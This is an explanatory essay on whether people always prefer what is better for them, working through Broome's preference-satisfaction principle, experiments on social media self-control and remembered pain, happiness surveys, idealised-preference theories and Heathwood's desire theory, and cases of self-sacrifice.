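If his dentist is right, Broome's toothbrushing refutes the preference-satisfaction principle for people's actual preferences in the dispositional sense. The principle may still hold for well-informed preferences, and the example doesn't show how often people are in his position.

People sometimes choose what is worse for them because they lack information. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) describes a thirsty man who drinks from a river without knowing that it is polluted, and falls ill. Heathwood thinks that well-being consists in getting what you want, but he agrees that the man would have been better off staying thirsty, because the illness frustrates so many of his other desires.

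In another of Heathwood's examples, someone knows that he needs a tooth drilled and that going to the dentist is in his long-term interest, but he still has no desire to go, and telling him more about teeth wouldn't change that.

To find out how common such mistakes are, researchers need to know both what people choose and what is better for them. A defender of the principle can object to any measure of what is better. If someone takes a job that she expects to make her less happy, the defender can reply that happiness may not be all that is good for her. This objection is much weaker against some of the evidence than against the rest.

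### Preferences that reverse as the day approaches

Broome also thinks that preferences inaccurately reflect the balance between present and future good, and that economists rely on them too much when deciding how far to discount the future.

Suppose a woman gives every later benefit 0.7 of the weight she gives to a benefit today, however much later it comes. She can have either a benefit of 100 on Friday or a benefit of 130 on Saturday.

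| When she compares them | Weight of 100 on Friday | Weight of 130 on Saturday | She prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On Friday | 100 | 0.7 × 130 = 91 | the 100 |
| A month earlier | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 130 = 91 | the 130 |

Her two preferences are about the same pair of options, so they can't both match her good. If the 130 is better for her, her preference on Friday is wrong, and if the 100 is better, her preference a month earlier was wrong. If neither is better, she was wrong both times, since the principle implies that whatever she prefers is better for her. So we can tell that the principle fails for her at least one of these times without measuring how well off she is.

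By Friday, nothing has changed except how close the two benefits are, and it is hard to see how that could alter which of them makes her life as a whole go better. That makes it hard to defend the possible reply that the 130 was better for her until Friday and then stopped being better.

This argument works only because her preferences conflict. Suppose instead that she discounted benefits by 30 per cent for each day of delay. The 130 would always come one day later than the 100, so she would prefer the 100 however far away both were, and would never change her mind. Yet she would give a benefit ten days away less than 3 per cent of the weight of the same benefit today. Most people would call that short-sighted, and Broome's complaint seems to cover it. But to show that she is wrong, he would first have to settle how the good at different times adds up to the good of a life.

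### Paying for a limit on your own phone

Economists say people have a self-control problem when they intend to do less of something in the future but struggle to follow through when the time comes. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) looked for this problem among social media users. In 2020 they recruited around 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and asked them to install an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits, which took effect the next day. Once a person reached a limit, her phone blocked the app in question.

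The researchers neither required nor rewarded setting a limit, but 89 per cent of the group set one. Over 12 weeks the group spent an average of 22 minutes a day (about 16 per cent) less on social media than the control group. Its members were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

People who always chose what was better for them would have no reason to pay for a time limit on themselves. The limit does nothing for a woman who would stop after half an hour anyway, and it makes her worse off if she would carry on because that is better for her. She has a reason to pay only if she expects to make a choice tomorrow that she disapproves of today.

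People might break a plan to limit their time online because something new makes it worth staying longer, such as a friend's wedding photographs. This would explain why they change their minds, but not why they pay for something that stops them from doing so.

The limits don't prove that the plan is right and the evening's choice wrong. Allcott and colleagues side with the plan, but people planning tomorrow may underestimate how much good an idle hour will do them. Even so, one of the two preferences has to be mistaken, as with Friday and Saturday, and we don't need a survey of anyone's happiness to know it. (A recommender system that learns only from what people watch has data on the evening's choice and none on the plan.)

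To estimate how much of their own use people disapprove of in this way, Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to their results. They estimated that participants would use social media 48 minutes a day less, or 31 per cent less, if they had no self-control problems. Part of this extra use comes from habit, because using social media today makes people use it more later. To measure the habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by about 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments ended they were still using social media for 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

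The 31 per cent is less certain than the 22 minutes because it depends on the model. The limits removed less than half of the use that the model attributes to self-control problems, perhaps because someone who doesn't foresee a lapse won't set a limit to prevent it. *Digital Addiction* (2021), the same economists' original report of the experiment, found signs that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems.

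The effect also varied widely between participants. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting limits that fitted their stated ideals. Allcott and colleagues think the limits would probably have had less effect without this guidance. But when they reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems rose.

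People may still be better off with social media than without it. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year for all American users. They also cite estimates that individual platforms provide Americans with benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. If these figures are even roughly right, many people are right to use social media but spend more time on it than is good for them.

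### Do people feel better when they leave?

The same experiment measured well-being directly, with surveys. Among participants whom the researchers paid to cut down, an overall index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population past about 4 people in 100. Among those who could set limits, it rose by 0.04, which could easily be chance. The improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, and the researchers found no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

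People who left a platform completely improved by similar amounts. In a 2020 study, Allcott and colleagues report that four weeks off Facebook raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. In a 2025 study, an additional five weeks off Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05.

A defender of the principle can accept these results. Someone who stays on Facebook might concentrate slightly less well but keep up with old friends, and if she cares more about the friends, she may be right to stay. The limits are harder to explain away, because participants paid to restrict their own choices.

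Many people use a platform that they wish didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied how college students value TikTok and Instagram, using experiments that gave them a real incentive to answer truthfully. According to The Hamilton Project's summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the students valued four weeks of TikTok at $55 on average if everyone else kept using it. But users would on average have paid $24 for the whole campus, themselves included, to lose TikTok. With non-users included, the average rose to $43. When asked why they used a product that they wanted everyone to lose, students most often cited fear of missing out.

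This looks like a striking case of people choosing what is worse for them, but it isn't one. A typical student in this position ranks three situations, from best to worst:

1. Nobody on campus has TikTok.
2. Everyone has TikTok, including her.
3. Everyone has TikTok except her.

She can't bring about the first situation by herself. She chooses the one she prefers of the other two, and if being left out would make her miserable, that one is also better for her. So she may always prefer what is better for her.

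The finding is more of a problem for economists who infer people's welfare from what they buy or use. Their data cover only her choice between the second situation and the third, and from this they would conclude that TikTok benefits her by $55. To learn that she would be better off if it disappeared, they would have to ask her about that option, because she can't choose it in a market.

### Choosing to repeat the longer pain

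In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested whether people would choose more pain over less. Thirty-two male students at the University of California each went through two trials. In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters warmed the water by about one degree. The water was still unpleasant at the end, but less so for most students.

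The students expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69 per cent) chose the long one. In a second version of the experiment, 24 of 37 did.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this by proposing that people remember an unpleasant experience mostly by its worst and last moments, and that its length makes little difference. The worst moments of the two trials were about equally bad, but the long trial had a milder ending. The results fit this explanation. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with only 5 of the 11 who felt little or no relief.

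We can call the choice a mistake only if we assume that adding pain to the end of an experience can't make it better. A defender of the principle could question this by citing Broome, who thinks a life may be better if it doesn't get worse towards the end. Perhaps 90 seconds of pain that eases towards the end is better than 60 seconds of pain that doesn't. Kahneman and colleagues reply that nothing the students said suggested that the extra pain was worth having. They also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have chosen to keep their hand in the water. They didn't test this, but it is hard to disagree.

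The students' own answers count more heavily against the defender. On average they reported that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, although it contained all the discomfort of the short one and more. Someone who valued a gentle ending for its own sake wouldn't need to believe that. The students seem to have wanted the less painful trial and been wrong about which one it was. After comparing how long the trials had lasted, one of them muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Their error makes the choice like Broome's toothbrushing, and a mistake on nearly any theory of well-being.

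We can infer little from the 69 per cent about how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life, because the researchers designed the two trials to produce them. But the same pattern appears outside the laboratory. In another study, Kahneman and Donald Redelmeier asked patients to rate their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but their length made no significant difference to how bad the patients later judged them to be.

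Should a doctor prolong a painful procedure with a few milder minutes so that the patient remembers it as less bad? Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree to this if a doctor described it, but that most who had been through both versions would choose the longer one again. They leave open which preference should count. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, replies that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. Either way, the two preferences concern the same pair of procedures, so they can't both match what is better for the patient.

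### Choosing against your own happiness

The broadest evidence comes from a survey about ordinary decisions. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, put imaginary choices to 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 that allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allows six. In most versions of the survey, people said which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

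The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. The rate varied a lot between decisions, as some of the Cornell results show. The figures are percentages and leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| First option or second option | Chose the happier option | Happier with the first, chose the second | Happier with the second, chose the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An apple or an orange | 95 | 3 | 2 |
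| More sleep or more income | 75 | 23 | 1 |
| Socialising or sleep | 77 | 6 | 17 |
| A selective college or a more sociable one | 75 | 3 | 22 |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 62 | 35 | 3 |

If the mismatches came only from careless answers, they should go in both directions about equally often, as they do for the fruit. In the other rows they mostly go one way. Across all seven choices between money and something else, people were more likely to choose the money than to expect it to make them happier.

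The true share of these choices that go against people's good may not be 17 per cent. The figure could be too low, because the survey asked only what people expected. Someone who chooses the higher salary because she wrongly thinks it will make her happier counts as a match. The figure could also be too high, because seeing both questions together may have led people to exaggerate the contrast. When the researchers put the two questions to different people, the average gap between the answers was about two-thirds as large.

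The choices were also imaginary, so in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues surveyed 561 American medical students about a real one, their choice of hospital residency. The students' choices matched their answers about satisfaction with life more closely than their answers about how happy they would feel. The earlier survey had a similar result, with choices in the Denver sample going against expected life satisfaction 11 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for each measure of happiness. So the number of apparent mistakes depends partly on which question the researchers ask.

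The defender's objection is strongest here. Benjamin and colleagues found that a sense of purpose, control over one's life, social status and the happiness of one's family all helped to predict what the Cornell students would choose, even after allowing for the students' own expected happiness. A student who chooses the practical career to have more control over her life may be right that it is better for her, even though she expects to be less happy. But if she chooses it for her family's happiness, she might be doing so for their sake and not her own. When asked directly, only 7 per cent of the Cornell students said that any mismatches between their answers were mistakes.

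Another of their questions supports the same point. They asked some students whether they would rather have been born in 1950 or 1990, and in which case they would expect to be happier. Most answered 1990 to both. Among the rest, more preferred 1990 but expected to be happier if born in 1950 than the reverse. It would be odd to insist that these students had all chosen what was worse for them.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such mismatches. Benjamin and colleagues say that psychologists often equate a person's welfare with the happiness she experiences, and that some treat choices against expected happiness as mistakes. On that view, the 17 per cent is a rough rate of error. Economists more often judge welfare by what people choose, in which case the figure shows only that people care about things besides happiness.

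One question in the survey avoids this dispute because it does not depend on a measure of happiness. The researchers also asked many of the participants which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and in 28 per cent of cases it was not the one they thought they would choose. These people seem to disown their choices. But people can want themselves to choose something because it is right, and not because it is better for them. Two of the choices were between something more fun or convenient and what people might consider the right thing to do. The 28 per cent therefore includes other kinds of lapses as well as choices that are worse for the person making them.

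### Could a defender reject every measure?

A defender of the principle might accept only choices as evidence of what is good for people. That would rule out surveys of happiness but not the phone limits, because setting a limit and paying to keep it are choices too.

Choices can also mislead when people care about the act of choosing. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* gives the example of Norma, who has money to divide and would most like a third party to decide to give her all of it. But if we ask her to choose between that arrangement and dividing the money herself, she feels responsible for the outcome, so she divides it equally. Someone who used her choices to decide on her behalf would wrongly conclude that she wanted an equal split. No further choice could correct the error, because she would feel responsible for that one too.

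The paper's remedy is to combine the two kinds of evidence. Researchers would use people's reports to find out what states of mind each option produces, then use people's choices to find out which states they prefer. This gives self-reports a role even for someone who thinks preferences determine well-being. But the method leaves out anything that matters to a person without affecting her state of mind, such as whether her children prosper after her death.

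Later regret doesn't by itself show that a choice was bad, because people also regret choices that they don't think were mistakes. Only 7 per cent of the Cornell students called their mismatches mistakes, but 23 per cent thought they would regret them. Someone who gives up a career she loves for a secure one can regret the loss and still believe she was right. Regret is better evidence when we can point to a fact that the person got wrong, as with the students who misremembered which trial hurt more, or when her own choices conflict.

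These tests can identify particular mistakes, but they can't show how often people choose badly overall, because researchers choose which decisions to study. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that most decisions may be minor ones, like choosing between an apple and an orange. In the choices they designed to resemble important decisions in students' lives, between 17 and 38 per cent of the answers went against what the students expected would make them happier. Some of those students presumably had good reasons. Still, people could choose well nearly all the time because most choices are easy, yet go wrong much more often when choosing a career or a place to live.

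## Would the principle hold for well-informed and rational preferences?

Many of the clearest mistakes come from getting a fact wrong. The students who asked to repeat the longer cold-water trial misremembered how much it had hurt, and Broome brushed thoroughly because he had a false belief about his teeth. So perhaps what is better for a person is what she would prefer if she made no such mistakes. Broome offers this as a more sophisticated version of the principle:

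> **Idealised version.** A is better for a person than B if and only if she would prefer A to B in ideal conditions.

Broome says that the person must be well informed, and that most people would also require her to think rationally. This version of the principle gives an answer even when a person's actual preference is mistaken. If Broome had known what his dentist knows, he would presumably have preferred a quick brush, so a quick brush is better for him.

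Information can correct failures of both halves of the principle. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. She prefers what is worse for her. Sobel also imagines that he would love the taste of pineapple if he tried it. Someone like that who has never tasted pineapple may not prefer it to his usual apple, even though it would be better for him.

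Broome thinks the idealised version is undoubtedly nearer the truth than the original, but still open to many objections. He doesn't go through them because other writers have done so thoroughly. Several of the objections depend on exactly what the ideal conditions are.

### What counts as ideal?

Harsanyi distinguished the preferences a person shows in her behaviour from her "true" preferences, which are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. He also wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as envy and malice. This is a moral restriction, since a spiteful person may be fully informed.

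In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure for identifying rational desires. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, and the desires that survive are rational. If her craving for cigarettes would fade once she had properly taken in what they do to her lungs, the craving isn't rational.

Arneson's version, as Voorhoeve explains in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, is concerned only with what a person would prefer for herself after deliberating for as long as would help, with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Arneson wanted a public standard of welfare that stays as close as possible to each person's own view and departs from it only where she values something because of ignorance or bad reasoning.

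These three versions all depend on what the person would prefer if she were better informed. Railton saw that this can be the wrong test of what is better for her. Suppose a woman arrives in Lisbon for the first time with enough money for either a guidebook or a good lunch. If she knew everything about Lisbon, she would have no use for a guidebook and would prefer the lunch. But it doesn't follow that the lunch is better for her as she is, because without a guidebook she may miss everything she came to see.

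Railton's solution is to treat the fully informed woman as an adviser. He asks what she would want her actual, uninformed self to want. The adviser knows that her actual self is lost in Lisbon, so she recommends the guidebook.

This change also helps with acquired tastes. Heathwood quotes James Griffin's remark that you would do him no favour by giving him caviar now, even if he would want it once he had learnt to appreciate it. An adviser can take into account that Griffin has not yet acquired the taste.

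Heathwood points out that the adviser might not wish Griffin well, since a fully informed Griffin might feel only disdain for his ignorant actual self. We could stipulate that the adviser is benevolent, but then the account seems circular, because what is good for Griffin would be whatever someone who wants what is good for him would want him to have.

A better fix might be to suppose that the adviser is about to forget what she knows and live the life she recommends. She would then have a self-interested reason to choose well. Sobel worries that someone who had known so much might think she would be better off dead than back in an ordinary life, much as people might feel about living with severe brain damage. That would make her a bad judge of whether ordinary life is worth living. But she could still rank a guidebook above a lunch, and most uses of the principle involve comparisons like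 that.

### Can anyone appreciate every possible life?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the preferences we would have if we were fully informed are an unworkable standard of well-being. His premises are that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave us unable to experience another without bias.

A musician who remembers years of touring can't find out what convent life is like for a nun who entered at 18 and has known no other adult life. Sobel therefore considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. But remembering the convent alongside the tours may be very different from living there with no memory of touring. The process might also drive her mad. Since a person's outlook changes over the years, her informed self at 20 and her informed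 self at 60 may also give conflicting advice.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that such an adviser would have any authority. In a review of her paper, Kurt Norlin illustrates the point with a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to appreciate how much this hurts them. But if the woman has none, she may not care what a more empathetic version of her would want.

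Rosati also doubts that the adviser is possible. It takes a different sort of person to appreciate a life of sympathy than to appreciate a life of obtuseness, so choosing between them isn't like choosing between two flavours of ice cream. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have no settled character on which to base a preference for either.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, partly answers the problem about authority by proposing that we count a person's ideals among the things that motivate her. The tactless woman then has a reason to listen to a kinder version of herself if she already wishes she were kinder, but the objection stands if she has no such wish.

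Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. A better reply is that we rarely need her, because the principle concerns only two things at a time. Broome needs to know about enamel to compare two ways of brushing his teeth, but he doesn't need to know about life in a convent. Norlin also notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. They would not apply to an account that requires only what she is capable of knowing.

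There is another reason to require less information. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds it appealing to think that a person's good depends on something in herself, since otherwise she might have no reason to take an interest in it. But he also argues that her fully informed counterpart would be so different from her that it is hard to see how the counterpart's motives could be relevant to her good. This difference grows as we add to what the counterpart knows.

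Modest information doesn't solve every problem, because people sometimes have to choose between very different lives. Suppose some well-informed versions of a woman would recommend the convent and others would recommend touring. crazy88, who writes on the forum LessWrong, and a co-author suggest letting different versions of a person vote and trade, as in a parliament. They offer this as a way to estimate what the person values, and don't claim that the vote defines it. As a definition, it would be arbitrary, because someone would have to decide which versions could vote.

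A simpler response is that neither life is better for her, which fits Broome's view that many careers have no ranking. The idealised version of the principle also allows this, because if there is no fact about which life she would prefer, it doesn't imply that either is better.

### Is there a rational self beneath the errors?

Fumagalli defends a modest theory of this kind, based on "informed" preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgement. These preferences needn't be fully informed or perfectly consistent, and how much a person needs to know can depend on the choice. Someone presumably needs to know more to choose an operation than to choose a soup. He thinks that theories based on "ideal" preferences, the ones a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, are untenable.

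The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that theories of this kind assume an "inner rational agent". They are criticizing economists who try to recover people's underlying preferences by removing the errors from their choices. This makes sense only if people have consistent underlying preferences, and Infante and his colleagues see no general reason to think that people do.

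Suppose a woman takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the canteen counter. She knows how both taste and how both affect her health. There may be no answer to what she would choose if she reasoned perfectly, because she hasn't made an error of fact or logic that we could correct. If we invent a preference for her, it has little to do with her welfare.

Fumagalli replies that his theory sets conditions on preferences and doesn't require any particular psychological process behind them. He uses an approach developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel to show how this could work:

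1. If a person never chooses B when A is available, A is better for her.
2. If she sometimes chooses A and sometimes B, depending on features of the situation that don't matter to her welfare, it is indeterminate which is better.
3. Choices that rest on a demonstrable mistake don't count. A mistake of this sort is one where she misreads the options, given the information she has, and would otherwise have chosen something else.

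If a diner orders a dish because he overlooked the word "peanuts" on the menu, the third rule lets us ignore his order. None of these rules mentions an inner agent, so Fumagalli's reply succeeds against the objection as Infante and colleagues put it.

But the rules imply that neither the cake nor the fruit in the canteen is determinately better for the woman. If the fruit is in fact better for her, perhaps because her health is poor, then something can be better for her without her having an informed preference for it, and half of the principle fails. So anyone who gives this reply has to insist that there is no further fact about which is better. This is believable for cake and fruit, but less believable when the order of the options on a form decides whether someone joins a pension scheme.

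### Can anyone find out what she would prefer?

Even if people have informed preferences, economists can't infer them directly from behaviour. What Broome buys and does shows that he prefers to brush thoroughly, but not what he would do if he knew more. Sugden calls the hope of reconstructing such preferences "a mirage", and other critics say one set of choices often fits several reconstructions.

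Fumagalli answers that economists have more to go on than purchases. They can ask factual questions to check whether people understood a choice, or track their eyes to see whether they noticed all the options. They can also show people their own inconsistencies. In experiments, people who realise that their choices are intransitive are often willing to revise them. (Choices are intransitive if, for example, someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, but juice to tea.)

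Evidence that doesn't give a single answer may still give a range. Suppose the amount a man will pay for a new bus service varies between £4 and £7 a week, depending on how researchers word the question. An economist can conclude that he would be better off with the service at £3 and worse off with it at £8, but she can't tell whether he would be better off with it at £5.

This reply works well for mistakes about facts, but less well for preferences that reverse as the day approaches. The woman choosing between Friday's benefit and Saturday's may know everything about both. Consistency requires her to give up one of her preferences, but it doesn't determine which. Fumagalli says that consistency and information are fallible guides which at least narrow down the possibilities. That seems right, but it leaves out many of the decisions about saving and self-control that economists most want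 answers about.

Limiting the principle to well-informed and rational preferences also weakens one of the original reasons for it. Actual preferences appealed to economists because they are observable. An economist who has to work out what people would prefer if they knew more must first decide what they need to know and which of their choices were mistakes.

Some critics add that defenders of informed preferences never settle whether a preference is a pattern of choices or a mental attitude. Fumagalli thinks different definitions suit different purposes, so the theory needn't adopt just one. This is reasonable for an economist building models. But the definition still determines whether a well-informed smoker who would rather stop but carries on is a counterexample, as it did for the original principle. Unless defenders choose a definition in advance, they can switch to whichever one avoids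 the counterexample.

### Does "ideal" bring in another standard?

Another objection applies even if people have informed preferences and we can discover them. Hausman and McPherson deny that preferring one thing to another makes the first better for a person, whatever conditions we put on the preference.

Fumagalli replies that defenders can agree that health and friendship are good for people and still hold that they are good because people have informed preferences for them. He also says that in many cases nobody disputes that satisfying an informed preference makes someone better off, and that rival theories also face disputed cases.

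These points are fair, but they don't show that preferring something makes it good. If health were good for people for some other reason, and well-informed people could see this, they would still nearly always prefer to be healthy. Fumagalli also claims that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to give people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". This supports his theory only if we can measure the payoffs without using those same preferences, and in that case welfare seems to be something other than satisfying them.

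The philosopher David Enoch makes a related point in a passage that appears in *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's online summary of this debate. We have a reason to keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If whatever the watch displayed were the right time, a flat battery would do no harm. Likewise, if things are good because we prefer them, it is hard to see why ignorant preferences need correcting.

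A defender can answer Enoch without bringing in another standard. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the happy marriage she imagines, which isn't the one she would get. Information matters because it shows her which option would give her what she wants.

We can defend consistency in the same way. A man who prefers juice to tea, coffee to juice and tea to coffee will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps he has his tea back and is threepence poorer, which is a loss by his own standards.

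This answer gives a good reason for idealising, but it makes a person's more basic wants more important than her informed preferences. It also gives no reason to correct preferences that don't frustrate any of her other wants. In an example from John Rawls, a talented man wants above all to count the blades of grass on lawns. Heathwood thinks it is hard to see why knowing more must make him stop wanting this, though perhaps it would. Someone who is sure that it would may be assuming that counting grass isn't good for him, which relies on a standard of good that doesn't depend on what he wants.

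Finally, Fumagalli considers the objection that if desires are more basic than preferences, economists should replace preferences with desires. He replies that desires can be vague, and that people who defend using them disagree about which ones count and how they relate to welfare. He also rejects measuring welfare directly from brain activity, because similar brain processes can produce both good and bad choices. He seems right about the brain. The problems with desires are a reason for caution, but they don't show that preferences are a better basis for welfare, since people also disagree about which preferences count.

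### Keeping actual desires

Heathwood counts people's actual desires rather than idealised ones. In the simple theory he defends, satisfying a desire is good for a person, and frustrating it is bad, in proportion to the desire's strength. The theory counts only what a person desires for its own sake. How well a life goes is the sum of these amounts.

We can apply this to the thirsty man by the polluted river. Suppose his desires have the strengths in brackets:

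| His desire | If he drinks | If he stays thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To quench his thirst now (4) | +4 | −4 |
| Not to feel sick tonight (6) | −6 | +6 |
| To go walking tomorrow (3) | −3 | +3 |
| Total | −5 | +5 |

Heathwood thinks that quenching the man's thirst is good in itself, although drinking is worse for him overall. To test this, Heathwood asks us to compare drinking with not drinking over only the first few minutes, before the man falls ill. In those minutes the man is clearly better off if he drinks.

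Heathwood treats the man who won't go to the dentist in the same way. Staying at home satisfies one desire but frustrates many later ones, when he has toothache and can't eat what he likes, so we don't have to guess whether he would want to go if he were more rational.

Advertising can also create desires that seem bad for people. Suppose someone watches infomercials late at night and longs for a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair. On Heathwood's view, getting a thing benefits a person only if he still wants it while he has it. So if the longing has gone by the time the machine arrives, getting it does him no good. If he still likes it, Heathwood says he is better off, unless he could not afford it.

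Heathwood's theory has a clear advantage over the idealised version in the case of a man who feels guilty about past crimes and takes a dull, exhausting job to punish himself. He may know exactly how miserable the job will be and prefer it for that reason. Unless his guilt is irrational, the idealised version implies that the job is better for him. On Heathwood's theory, the job satisfies his desire to be badly off, but all day it frustrates his desire to be doing something else. Those frustrations can outweigh the one satisfaction and leave him badly off.

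This case can produce a paradox. Suppose the man has two frustrated desires of strength 3, and a desire of strength 10 for his total to be negative. Without the last desire, his total is −6. That seems to satisfy the last desire, which brings the total to +4, but then the total isn't negative and the desire isn't satisfied. Heathwood replies that every theory has to deal with puzzles like this. If someone's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied, we get a contradiction without mentioning welfare.

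On Heathwood's theory, a person's own desires still determine what is good for her. But the theory also implies that staying at home is worse for the man who prefers it to going to the dentist, so the preference-satisfaction principle is false even if the theory is true.

Heathwood himself thinks the theory is probably false because of desires for things remote from a person's own life, rather than because of ignorant or irrational desires. For example, someone might want a stranger he once met on a train to do well. If the stranger does well, he gets what he wanted, but it is hard to see how this makes him better off. Idealising the desire wouldn't solve the problem, because he could be well informed and perfectly rational and still have it.

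## What if people prefer things for the sake of others?

Most of the counterexamples so far involve a mistake or a lapse. Broome was wrong about his teeth, and many of the social media users couldn't keep to their own plans. But someone can also prefer what is worse for her without either, because she cares about something besides herself. A campaigner may go to prison for a cause, and a doctor may stay in a city during an epidemic because she thinks it is her duty.

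Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, gives the example of a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive private college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy. After thinking it over carefully, he kills himself in a way that looks like an accident, and all four sons finish college and live happily. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, adds that the sons would otherwise have had decent but less happy lives. Their father would have felt guilty from time to time, but he would have got over it and had a long and satisfying life. He knows all of this when he decides.

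The father prefers the short life to the long one, although the long one would clearly have been better for him. The idealised version of the preference-satisfaction principle also fails in this case, because the father already has all the information he needs.

Overvold uses such cases to argue against any theory that identifies a person's interests with what she most wants to do. Thomas Schwartz made much the same argument independently in 1982. Applied to the preference-satisfaction principle, it goes like this:

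1. If a person prefers A to B, A is better for her than B.
2. A person who acts freely, knowing what her options involve, does what she most prefers.
3. So a person who acts freely and knowingly does what is best for her.
4. She sacrifices her own good only if she freely and knowingly does something that is worse for her than another of her options.
5. So nobody ever sacrifices her own good.
6. But some people do.
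7. So the first step is false, unless the second is.

The second step is hard to deny on the dispositional definition of preference, which says that a person prefers what she would choose. You might object that people who act from duty often do what they don't want to do. Overvold replies that he uses "want" to cover any motive, so someone who acts from duty wants to do her duty. The dispositional definition also covers any motive.

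A defender of the principle could instead deny the sixth step, and say that people who seem to make sacrifices would have felt even worse if they hadn't. This is sometimes true. Heathwood agrees that if guilt would have left a donor worse off than giving her money away, she sacrifices nothing, though we can still admire her generosity. But the defender needs this to be true of every apparent sacrifice, and the father would have recovered from his guilt.

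### Is the principle a form of egoism?

Schwartz says that the view he is attacking amounts to psychological egoism, the claim that people aim only at their own good, but the two claims are different. An egoist has to say that the father really wanted something for himself, such as the satisfaction of feeling like a good parent. Someone who accepts the preference-satisfaction principle can agree that he was thinking only of his sons. She only has to add that the life in which they went to college was better for him because he preferred it.

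In *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, Sobel (1998) makes a similar point about theories that connect all of a person's preferences with her well-being. On these theories, how much she cares about other people determines how much she benefits when they do well, and her own good doesn't limit how much she can care about them.

So even if psychologists refuted egoism by showing that people have unselfish motives, the principle might still be true. The principle could also be false even if egoism were true, since a completely selfish person can drink from a polluted river by mistake.

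The father is a problem for both readings of the principle. On the tracking reading, people prefer what is better for them because they notice it and care about it enough, but the father shows that they sometimes care more about something else. Hausman and McPherson allow for this by treating preferences as evidence of welfare only when people aim at their own good. The constitutive reading doesn't depend on what people aim at, but it implies that the father gave up nothing, which is very hard to believe.

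### The stranger on the train

In the father's case, the principle counts a great loss as a gain. It can also count something as a gain when it seems to make no difference to the person at all, as in Heathwood's example of the stranger on a train. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, gives a fuller version, in which the stranger has what people believe is a fatal disease. Parfit feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and later the stranger recovers without Parfit's knowing. Parfit finds it implausible that this makes his own life go better. (The train comes from an earlier passage in the same book, as Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, explains.)

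Parfit prefers the stranger's recovery to the stranger's death, and would have chosen it if he could. So the principle implies that the recovery is better for Parfit. He doesn't sacrifice anything, so a theory that allows for self-sacrifice may still give the wrong answer here.

It doesn't help much to suppose that Parfit hears the news. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, points out that even if you wanted the recovery all along and learn of it, the recovery doesn't seem to make you better off merely because you wanted it. The news might cheer you up, but then the benefit is your good mood.

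### Sympathy and commitment

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two kinds of concern for others in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". As Sobel explains it, you act from sympathy when another person's suffering hurts you too, and from commitment when it doesn't hurt you but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it.

Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, notes that Sen calls actions based on sympathy "egoistic". If your friend's toothache makes you miserable, for example, driving her to the dentist relieves you as well as her, so your choice may be a fair guide to your own good. A choice made from commitment needn't be, because you may expect no benefit from it.

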